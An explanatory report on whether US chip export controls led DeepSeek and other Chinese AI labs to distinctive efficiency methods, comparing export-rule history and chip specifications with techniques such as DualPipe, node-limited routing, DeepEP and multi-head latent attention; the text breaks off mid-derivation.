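# Did chip export controls lead Chinese AI labs to different discoveries?

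## What were Chinese labs short of, and what would count as a divergent discovery?

US export controls on AI chips limit which advanced processors, and which tools for making them, companies may sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022 and has revised them several times since. Over the same years, Chinese AI labs have published techniques for training and running large models on less hardware. The best known come from DeepSeek, whose models V3 and R1 drew worldwide attention around the turn of 2025.

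The controls made chips scarce, and that scarcity may have pushed Chinese researchers towards methods that American labs, with plenty of chips, had no reason to look for. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) says that such restrictions give the restricted country a strong incentive to innovate, and offers DeepSeek as an example. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the US policy institute RAND, calls that view flawed, since American labs also work constantly on efficiency and a lab with few chips can run fewer experiments. The dispute matters for estimating the length of a lead, meaning the number of months before a rival matches the leading developer. If a shortage of chips reliably produces better methods, then the controls extend the lead by less than they seem to, but if well-supplied labs find the same methods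 anyway, the shortage only holds Chinese labs back.

A chip supplies several things, and export controls have restricted different ones at different times. Saying that Chinese labs were "short of chips" is therefore too imprecise to settle whether the controls led them to different discoveries.

### What a chip supplies

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. Its H100 was the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, so it is the natural baseline for comparing other chips.

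A GPU's most obvious function is arithmetic. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, according to alpha-one-index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*.

A chip also supplies memory, which has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. In 16-bit form each takes two bytes, so together they fill about 1,340 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes seventeen H100s just to store the model.

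Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data travels from the memory to the arithmetic units, is separate from memory size. The H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If a model fills that memory and the chip must read all of it to produce each word, a single user gets at most about 42 words per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

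Finally, there is interconnect, the links between chips. Nvidia's NVLink joins the chips within one server, and a slower network, often InfiniBand, joins the servers. A large model runs across many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip is idle while it waits for data. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of its hardware, calculates how much link speed can matter. If the chips exchanged data over InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second, V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for one user. With links of 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical and leave out other delays, but only the links differ between the two cases.

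### How a language model uses them

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it processes the earlier text using a mechanism called attention. For every earlier token, the model computes a key and a value. The key is a list of numbers that the model compares with the current position, and the value is the information it passes on if the comparison shows that the token is relevant. Large models do this many times in parallel, in separate attention "heads".

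A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token. This store, called the KV cache, saves arithmetic but uses memory. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs 516 kilobytes of cache per token, according to Zhao and colleagues. A 100,000-token conversation with one user therefore takes up about 52 gigabytes, nearly two thirds of an H100's memory. The chip must also read the cache again for every token it writes, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of writing long before arithmetic does, as Zhao and colleagues explain.

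In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) divides much of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed to train V3 at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 405B, even though Llama is the smaller model. But all the experts must be held in memory, spread across many chips, and tokens must be sent over the links between chips to reach them.

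### What each rule took away

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category of restricted chip and put most applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. The stated aim was to keep advanced computing away from China's weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip fell into the category only if it met two conditions at once, which Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise. Its links had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, and its "total processing performance" had to reach 4,800. That second measure is

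TPP = 2 × MAC × b,

where MAC is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers involved. Each step counts as two operations, so for the H100 the result is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could keep selling a chip of any speed as long as its links were slow enough. It did so with the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 kept the H100's speed at the kinds of arithmetic AI uses, but its NVLink bandwidth was cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

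The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked its sale, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. RAND says the Commerce Department understood the mistake within a month of the first rule but took a year to correct it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it released in October and which took effect on 17 November. The new rule dropped link speed from the test, the parameter Nvidia had designed its chips for China around, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. From then on a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new limit on performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area.

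Nvidia responded with the H20. Its processing performance is 148 × 16, or 2,368, just below a 2,400 threshold in the tightened rules. The test no longer included link speed, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it, and the test did not cover memory either.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 989 | as H100 | 148 |
| Arithmetic, 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | as H100 | 296 |
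| Memory size | 80 GB | as H100 | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | as H100 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Links within a server (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Weaker than the H100 in | – | links | arithmetic |

The H20's figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* and the H800's link speed from Zhao and colleagues. For the rest of the H800 column the table relies on Del Sozzo and colleagues, who describe the chip as basically identical to the H100 apart from its links and its 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation and hardly at all for AI. (Nvidia's own data sheets often print arithmetic speeds twice as high, because they assume that the chip can skip half the numbers as zeros.)

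Labs that bought H800s in 2023 were short of bandwidth between chips, while those that bought H20s in 2024 were short of computing power. The H100 could do 6.7 times as much arithmetic as the H20, though the H20 had more and faster memory. Neither export chip had worse memory than the H100, which makes it harder to trace a memory-saving technique to the cut-down chips.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers stack beside an AI processor. The rule covered stacks sold separately but not those already inside a finished chip such as the H20, so it affected Chinese chip makers, especially Huawei, much more than labs that used Nvidia hardware. According to RAND, reports of the plan had circulated since July, and Chinese buyers had probably stockpiled enough memory to keep production going for a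 while.

Policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The government also blocked the H20 in April 2025, then promised licences three months later, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the legal basis for this step. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with 141 gigabytes of faster memory.

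The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that under the 2025 rules, the fastest chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the processing performance of the fastest one Nvidia could export to China, and that allowing H200 exports lowers the ratio to 3.54. But as of 24 February, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to the US export enforcement official cited in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top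 US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. In May 2026, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to ship such chips to Chinese-owned firms in other countries, but this requirement did not cover renting from a foreign owner. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses such rentals. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from evading the controls through third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance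 to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Linked sites that operate as one are counted together, and operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

At 15,800 units per chip, the threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 would be 2.7 times the threshold. Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, expects longer gaps between its models if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Unlike the earlier rules, which weakened one property of a chip, the November rule limits how much computing of any sort a Chinese lab can rent.

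### What DeepSeek had

DeepSeek was well stocked with chips when the controls began. Before October 2022, it had bought about 10,000 A100s for a cluster that RAND describes as the first of its kind in Asia. For V3 it used 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues say that their network design could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that they deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints." They do not name the rules, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute the H800's slower links to regulatory compliance. RAND also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as naming the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint.

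The figure of 2,048 covers only the chips in one training network. A lab also needs chips for trial runs, generating training data and serving its users. The Institute for Progress writes that H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the chips behind V3 and R1, so DeepSeek also had H20s, and its total must have been larger than the two known clusters suggest, though how much larger is uncertain. Nvidia chips were not rare in China. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* cites estimates that about one million of them reached the country legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own Ascend 910B chips.

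The shortage was therefore relative to the American leaders, and it was severe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus as the largest system in its data as of March 2025, with 200,000 chips, nearly a hundred times as many as the V3 cluster. The United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in the dataset and China 15%, though the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of global capacity. DeepSeek is still under pressure. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company was cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who do not pay.

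When Zhao and colleagues list the companies with "colossal" clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, they name Alibaba and ByteDance alongside Google, xAI and Meta. They class DeepSeek with Mistral, a French start-up that is not subject to any US embargo. By DeepSeek's own account, then, part of its chip shortage came from being a smaller company and would have existed without export controls. Alibaba is a useful comparison because it worked under the same rules with far more chips, as is Mistral, which had limited means but free access to the chip market.

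### Divergent and parallel discovery

A parallel discovery is a technique that two or more labs reach independently at about the same time. A divergent discovery is a technique that a compute-constrained lab finds and that labs with ample compute either do not find or do not pursue. A lab with ample compute may know that a method exists but see no reason to spend its engineers' time on it.

Four tests help to tell the two apart and to judge whether the controls had anything to do with a given technique:

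1. Resource: does the technique save the thing that was scarce for this lab at the time?
2. Timing: did it come after the restriction?
3. Independence: did labs with ample chips reach it on their own?
4. Stated reasons: what did its authors say they were trying to do?

The resource test is most informative when a lab was short of a specific resource. If a lab with H800s invents a way to send less data between chips, the link to the October 2022 rule is direct. If the same lab finds a way to use less memory, the case is weaker, because the H800 had as much memory as the H100. A lab with too few chips is short of everything, but if that general shortage counts, every saving passes the test. Ordinary cost pressure, which American companies also face, would produce the same savings.

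A technique's date can show that the export controls didn't cause it, but can hardly show that they did. A method from 2021 can't be a response to a rule from 2022, but a method from 2024 isn't necessarily one either, since efficiency was improving all along. RAND estimates that over twelve years, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. That makes eighteen halvings, or a factor of roughly 262,000, and most of them came before the controls. The date of a rule is also a poor guide to when a shortage began, because labs could keep using the chips they already had. DeepSeek still had its A100s after October 2022, and after November 2023 it could still use the H800s it had already bought.

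Independence is the hardest of the four to establish, because the leading American labs publish little about their methods. As RAND notes, they may have made similar breakthroughs and kept them private. The fact that an American lab hasn't published a technique is therefore weak evidence that it lacked it, and a discovery classed as divergent may need to be reclassified if someone publishes an older internal result. If an American lab uses a method a year after DeepSeek published it, the lab has adopted the method, which doesn't show that it would have discovered it alone. A Chinese lab can also catch up without discovering anything by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

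Authors should know why they did something, but they explain it afterwards and for an audience. A company has a motive to understate the effect of the controls if it wants them lifted, or to exaggerate the harm if it wants to look resourceful. The DeepSeek hardware paper gives two kinds of reason, both of which may well be true. It explains some design choices by the limits of the H800, and it also presents the whole effort as a way for smaller teams to keep up with companies that can afford enormous clusters.

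Some tests matter more than others. If a lab with plenty of chips reached a technique first, scarcity was not necessary for finding it, whatever the results of the other three tests. If no such lab did, but the technique saves a resource the constrained lab had plenty of, the discovery may be divergent but unrelated to the controls. Talent or a different research taste could explain it.

Mixture of experts is central to DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency, but it does badly on two of the tests. The design was already familiar outside China: NVIDIA advertised the H100 with a benchmark on a 395-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a variant of Google's Switch-XXL. It also saves arithmetic, which the H800 could do at full speed, and adds traffic on the links between chips, which were the H800's weak point. DeepSeek therefore needed to send less data between chips or keep them computing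 while the data moved.

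## How did DeepSeek train around slow links between chips?

NVLink, which connects the chips within a server, carries 400 gigabytes per second on the H800 and 900 on the H100, counting traffic in both directions. An H800 can therefore send at most 200 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its server, and about 160 in practice, according to Zhao and colleagues. To reach other servers, each of the eight chips has its own InfiniBand card, which sends at most 50 gigabytes per second and about 40 in practice. H100 clusters with the same cards get the same speed. The H800 was thus slower than the H100 only within a server, yet much of DeepSeek's work went into the traffic between servers.

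### Dividing a model among chips

Training a model takes far more memory than storing the finished one. Besides the parameters, the chips must hold the gradients (which show how each parameter should change), the optimiser's records of past gradients, and intermediate results from every layer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a technical report by Nvidia engineers, gives a total of about 12,900 gigabytes for Llama 405B, of which the parameters make up 810. Holding that much would take about 160 H100s, so every lab has to divide its model among many chips, and each way of dividing it puts a different load on the links between them.

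Tensor parallelism splits the tables of numbers within a layer among several chips. Each chip multiplies with its piece to get a partial result, and the chips must combine these results before they can continue. Because this happens in every layer, tensor parallelism needs fast links and works best among chips in the same server.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip sends its output only to the next chip, which takes little bandwidth. But some chips are idle at the start and end of each batch.

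Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips. In each layer with experts, the chips send every token to wherever its experts are (the "dispatch"), run the experts, and send the results back (the "combine"). DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so a forward pass takes 116 exchanges, and the backward pass takes another 116. When the experts are on several servers, unoptimised exchanges can take up to 60% of training time, Yan and colleagues report.

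### Training without tensor parallelism

DeepSeek trained V3 with pipeline and expert parallelism but without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues say is inefficient when NVLink bandwidth is limited. DeepSeek still uses tensor parallelism selectively to shorten delays when the finished model is answering users. Of the techniques in this section, leaving out tensor parallelism during training has the most direct connection to export controls. It saves the bandwidth that the H800 lacked, DeepSeek did it after the October 2022 rule, and Zhao and colleagues cite the slow links as the reason.

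The case for independence is weak. *ZeroPP* (2024) had proposed a training method without tensor parallelism ten months before V3 appeared. Nvidia's engineers, whose chips had not been cut down for export, also used very little tensor parallelism. Yan and colleagues tuned the training of DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s and again on 256 GB200s, a newer chip sold in racks of 72 that are all connected by NVLink. They did not split the experts on either system. V3's experts are small, and splitting them leaves multiplications too small to keep a chip busy. On the H100s they did split the attention layers in two, to save memory. On the GB200s, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each, they used no tensor parallelism at all, although those chips had by far the fastest links.

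Yan and colleagues knew DeepSeek's design, so they did not arrive at theirs independently, but their reasons for it (small experts and enough memory) have nothing to do with slow links. With H100s, DeepSeek might have split its attention layers as Nvidia did. The NVLink cut therefore probably affected DeepSeek's decision, but DeepSeek was choosing among known settings, which is hard to call a discovery.

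### DualPipe

In a pipeline, the last chip is idle until the first data has passed through all the others, and the first chip is idle while the last ones finish. Engineers call this idle time the bubble. They reduce it by cutting each batch of training data into micro-batches, so the chips can work on different pieces at once. In a pipeline of N chips, the bubble still lasts as long as N − 1 micro-batches, as *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) explains.

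Each micro-batch travels through the pipeline twice. The forward pass produces the model's predictions, and the backward pass runs from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradients. A common schedule called 1F1B ("one forward, one backward") alternates the two, so early micro-batches finish soon and free their memory. DualPipe, the schedule DeepSeek wrote for V3, also has the chips calculate during the expert exchanges.

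DualPipe splits the work on each micro-batch into four parts: attention, dispatch, the experts' calculations and combine. Dispatch and combine send data over the links between chips, while the other two parts are calculations. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so that a chip can calculate for one while the other's tokens are in transit.

DualPipe also splits the backward pass into two parts. Each chip calculates gradients for the inputs of its layers first, because the chip holding the previous layers needs them to continue. The gradients for a chip's own parameters aren't needed until later in the step, so DualPipe schedules that calculation for times when the chip would otherwise be idle.

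Finally, DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. In a pipeline of eight chips, the first chip holds both the first and the last stage of the model, and so does the eighth. Each chip can then pair forward work from one direction with backward work from the other, but the cluster has to store two copies of the parameters.

Zhao and colleagues measured 14 seconds of paired forward and backward work and 2.1 seconds of idle time in a 19.9-second training step on the V3 cluster. In Nvidia's tests on H100s, expert exchanges took 30 to 40% of each step even with fast communication software. Yan and colleagues reduced that to under 5% by adding a similar pairing schedule, modelled on DualPipe.

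Most of the ideas were older. Google's GPipe introduced micro-batches in 2018. Chimera, which Shigang Li and Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich published in 2021, already ran two pipelines in opposite directions, and *BitPipe* (2024) combined that idea with other refinements two months before V3. *BSIPipe* (2026), which reviews these schedules, notes that both Chimera and BitPipe need twice the parameter memory to run the second direction. Qi, Wan and colleagues at Sea AI Lab in Singapore introduced the split backward pass in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) and used it to raise throughput by up to 23% over 1F1B. DeepSeek's own contribution seems to be using paired passes to hide expert traffic.

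The Singapore group then found that DeepSeek had not needed the second direction. DeepSeek released the DualPipe code in February 2025. That same month, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the schedule consists of two mirrored halves. The first and eighth chips hold the same stages and do the same work at the same times. Keeping half the chips and attaching the later stages of one direction to the early stages of the other therefore gives a schedule with the same properties and no duplicate parameters. DeepSeek adopted the change as DualPipeV.

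The formulas below are DeepSeek's. In them, d is the number of chips, F is the time for a forward pass through one stage, B is the time for the whole backward pass, W is the part of B spent on parameter gradients, and F&B is the time for a paired forward and backward pass. The example assumes eight chips, with F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and F&B = 3. Because F&B equals F + B here, the example leaves out any time that pairing saves by letting chips exchange data while they compute.

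| Schedule | Idle time | Example | Copies of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (d − 1)(F + B) | 21 | 1 |
| Zero bubble (ZB1P) | (d − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 7 | 1 |
| DualPipe | (d/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 6 | 2 |
| Cut in half (DualPipeV) | ((d − 1)/2)(F&B + B − 3W) | 7 | 1 |

Splitting the backward pass accounts for nearly all of the reduction in idle time. The second direction saves one more unit of idle time but doubles the parameter memory. Cutting the schedule in half doubles the traffic between pipeline stages, but Qi and colleagues consider this minor compared with the expert exchanges.

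DualPipe saves time when links are slow, but the links that matter are mainly those between servers, so a lab training V3 on H100s would have wanted it too. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, say its purpose is to reduce the overhead of expert parallelism across servers, which H100 owners also face. When Yan and colleagues spread V3's experts over 64 H100s, they needed eight servers, and they call overlapping essential there. They left it out on GB200s, where all 64 chips were on one NVLink network. DualPipe came after the controls, but that proves little about whether the controls led to it. Zhao and colleagues do list it among their answers to the constraints of the H800, whose slower NVLink presumably made it somewhat more valuable.

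### Node-limited routing

V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 routed experts, which may be on eight different servers. Zhao and colleagues work through a setup with 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip. If sending one token over InfiniBand takes time t, sending it to experts on eight different servers takes 8t.

If two of a token's experts are on the same server, however, the token only needs to cross InfiniBand once. The chip that receives it can pass it on over NVLink, which is about four times as fast on the H800. The total is then Mt, where M is the number of servers holding the token's experts. If the eight experts were chosen at random, M would average about 5.3, though it could be as high as eight.

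V3 therefore limits M. Its experts form eight groups of 32, one group per server, and the router may use at most four groups for any token. This cuts traffic between servers from 8t to at most 4t, but the router sometimes has to pass over an expert it would otherwise have picked.

This technique reduces InfiniBand traffic by adding NVLink traffic, even though NVLink is slower on the H800 than on the H100. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink in each direction, which is nine times the speed of the InfiniBand card, compared with four times on the H800. Forwarding inside the server would be even faster on an H100, and H100 owners had at least as good a reason to limit the number of servers. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a response to the 4:1 ratio of the H800s they used, but without the export version's cut to NVLink the ratio would have been 9:1.

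The case that DeepSeek came up with the idea independently is stronger for node-limited routing than for DualPipe. Yan and colleagues cite DeepSeek's papers for selecting experts by group, which suggests that Nvidia took the idea from there. Node-limited routing may well be a divergent discovery, if no American lab was privately doing the same, but the cut in NVLink bandwidth is a poor explanation for it.

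*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation of models, reports that DeepSeek removed the cap on the number of servers and redesigned how it divides work among the chips to keep training efficient. DeepSeek seems to have accepted the cap because of the limits of its network and dropped it once it could.

### The communication kernels

A GPU uses some of its streaming multiprocessors, the parallel units that do its calculations, to pass tokens from one kind of link to another. DeepSeek wrote its own communication kernels (programs that run on the GPU) for this and published them as DeepEP. During training, the kernels occupy up to 20 of these units. According to Zhao and colleagues, the units move tokens in and out of the network card's buffers, forward them over NVLink, add up the results from different experts and convert number formats.

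Those units then can't do the model's own calculations. In Nvidia's tests of V3, reserving 20 of them made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. That was a reasonable trade on a chip with full arithmetic speed but slow links. Zhao and colleagues still consider it wasteful and ask chip makers for a separate co-processor to handle network traffic. When the finished model serves users, the network cards handle all the data exchanges.

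The same trade is available on the H100, and Nvidia's measurements show how much the H100 needs it. Dispatching tokens among 64 H100s took 9.2 milliseconds with the standard software and 4.6 with HybridEP, which Yan and colleagues describe as following the same principle as DeepEP. Among eight H100s in a single server, HybridEP took only 0.7 milliseconds, so the exchange took about seven times as long across eight servers as within one. On GB200s, going from eight chips to 64 raised the time from 0.4 to 0.7 milliseconds.

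Nvidia adopted DeepEP for training on H100s after DeepSeek published the code, though Nvidia already had parts of the method. Nvidia's standard communication library has a feature, PXN, that forwards network traffic over NVLink. DeepEP also relies on an Nvidia technology that lets a GPU send commands to the network card without going through the server's main processor. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2018 for this technology.

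DeepSeek's own history also counts against the controls as an explanation, because the company had already accepted slower links to save money when the better servers were legally on sale. For the cluster of 10,000 A100s that it bought before October 2022, it chose the PCIe version of the chip, which plugs into ordinary expansion slots, over Nvidia's DGX servers, where NVLink joins all the chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that this design halved construction costs, and that DeepSeek wrote two pieces of software, HFReduce and HaiScale, to overcome the hardware's limitations. The cluster reached 80% of the performance of Nvidia's DGX-A100 on less than 60% of the power.

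This engineering seems to have made up for most of what the H800 lacked. DeepSeek trained V3 at 432 trillion operations per second per chip, or 385 if attention is counted more strictly. Yan and colleagues reached 368 with the same model on H100s, which have full-speed NVLink, using DeepEP and a DualPipe-like schedule. This doesn't show that the H800 was faster, because the software and the number of chips differed and the two teams may not count operations in quite the same way. But if the slower NVLink still held DeepSeek back much, the H100s would probably have come out ahead.

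### How links limit the speed of answers

For their limits on V3's output speed, Zhao and colleagues assume an idealised system in which each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts, counting the shared one, and consists of about 7,000 numbers. Each number takes up one byte on the way to the experts and two bytes on the way back. Over InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second, the two exchanges in a layer together take

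(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 billion = 120.96 microseconds.

The system alternates between two micro-batches, calculating for one while it sends data for the other. This doubles the time per layer to 241.92 microseconds. V3 has 61 layers, so one token takes 14.76 milliseconds and a user gets at most about 67 tokens per second.

In a GB200 NVL72, the rack with 72 chips on one NVLink network, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. The exchanges then take 6.72 microseconds and generating a whole token takes 0.82 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both limits assume that the links run at full speed and that calculation never takes longer than communication. In practice, attention over a long conversation often takes most of the time. Zhao and colleagues had not tested the higher figure on real hardware.

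The gap between 67 and 1,200 is an estimate of what China loses because the later controls stop it from buying the GB200. The H800's NVLink speed does not appear in the calculation, so a cluster of H100s with the same InfiniBand cards would have the same limit of 67.

DeepSeek has become less worried about bandwidth since then. For V4 it wrote a single kernel that divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chip calculates for one wave, the tokens for the next are arriving and the results of the previous one are leaving. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this makes general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as running the steps separately. It also works out how much bandwidth is enough. An expert in V4's larger version performs 6hd operations on a token, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d, which is 3,072, is the width of the expert. Sending the token there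 and back takes 3h bytes. Communication can therefore hide completely behind calculation as long as

C ÷ B ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte,

where C is the chip's computing speed and B its link speed. Each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and DeepSeek advises chip makers that anything beyond this brings diminishing returns.

By this formula, an H800 running at its full 8-bit speed would need about 320 gigabytes per second, more than either of its links can send. The H20 does arithmetic less than a sixth as fast, so it would need only 48 gigabytes per second, which a single InfiniBand card can supply.

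## How does multi-head latent attention work, and did scarcity produce it?

Slow links limit how fast a model can answer. So does the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which a chip spends much of its time rereading in a long conversation. DeepSeek reduces this rereading with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which replaces the keys and values with one short list of numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek introduced MLA with its V2 model in May 2024 and kept it for V3.

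### Why rereading the cache is slow

When a model processes a prompt, it works on many tokens at once, so the chip can use each number it fetches from memory many times. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time, so each number gets less reuse. Serving many users together helps because the chip can fetch the parameters once and apply them to everyone's next token. But each conversation has its own cache, which the chip can't reuse for other users.

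In ordinary multi-head attention, each number in the cache takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) calculates that an H100 could do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte. The chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and the paper cites a case where a GPU ran at 7% of its capacity while generating text. To generate text faster, the model has to store fewer numbers or use each one in more operations.

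### Sharing keys and values

Google researchers had worked on this problem well before DeepSeek. Each attention head computes a query, a list of numbers that it compares with the keys of earlier tokens. In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which each head has its own query but all heads share one set of keys and values. With 128 heads, this shrinks the cache by a factor of 128. According to *Grouped Value Attention* (2026), multi-query attention sped up text generation but lowered quality and sometimes made training less stable.

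In 2023 Joshua Ainslie and colleagues, also at Google, published a compromise called grouped-query attention. It divides the heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one key and one value per token. With a moderate number of groups, they got nearly the quality of full multi-head attention and nearly the speed of multi-query attention. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 and Mistral's models use it, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models.

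Zhao and colleagues compare MLA with two other methods. A sliding window keeps only the most recent keys and values, which saves a lot of memory but weakens reasoning over long texts. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, with little loss of quality. It can shrink any cache, including MLA's, so the two methods can be combined.

### Compressing keys and values

MLA gives each head its own keys and values but stores only a compressed version, from which the model could compute them all. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations, which appear here in simpler notation. The list h, which has 7,168 numbers in V3, represents a token as it enters the attention layer. i stands for one of the 128 heads, and D, K, V and R are matrices that the model learns in training.

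| Step | Equation | Numbers in the result | Stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the token | c = D h | 512 | yes |
| Expand to a key for head i | kᵢ = Kᵢ c | 128 | no |
| Expand to a value for head i | vᵢ = Vᵢ c | 128 | no |
| Make a position key for all heads | r = RoPE(R h) | 64 | yes |

The compressed list c is the "latent vector" that gives the method its name. The query of each head has a content part qᵢ and a position part pᵢ, to match the two kinds of key. To decide how much attention to pay to an earlier token j, head i computes the score

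(qᵢ · kᵢⱼ + pᵢ · rⱼ) ÷ √(128 + 64).

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the earlier tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

In grouped-query attention, all the heads in a group use identical keys and values, whereas each head in MLA has its own expansion matrices and can extract something different from the same 512 numbers. If c consisted of the keys and values of two groups placed end to end, and each head's expansion matrices copied out its own group's keys and values, the result would be grouped-query attention with two groups. Apart from the handling of position, two-group attention is therefore a special case of MLA, and training can find something better.

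### Folding the expansion away

Expanding every latent vector each time the model writes a token would be ruinous. In V3 it would take 16.8 million multiplications per earlier token in each layer, 512 times as many as ordinary attention needs. But the chip can avoid this by changing the order of the calculation:

qᵢ · (Kᵢ cⱼ) = (Kᵢᵀ qᵢ) · cⱼ

Kᵢᵀ is Kᵢ with its rows and columns swapped. On the left, the chip rebuilds a key for every earlier token, while on the right it transforms the query once and compares the result directly with all the stored latent vectors. For the values, the chip can similarly take the weighted sum of the latent vectors first and then multiply it by Vᵢ once.

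The matrices are fixed after training, so engineers can fold Kᵢ into the matrix that produces the queries, and Vᵢ into the one that processes the output of attention. The chip then never computes separate keys and values for each head. Instead, all 128 heads use the same latent vector as both key and value.

The separate position key is necessary because of rotary position encoding, or RoPE. This method rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the score reflects how far apart two tokens are. If Pⱼ is the rotation for position j, and the model is writing at position t, rotating the expanded keys would give the score

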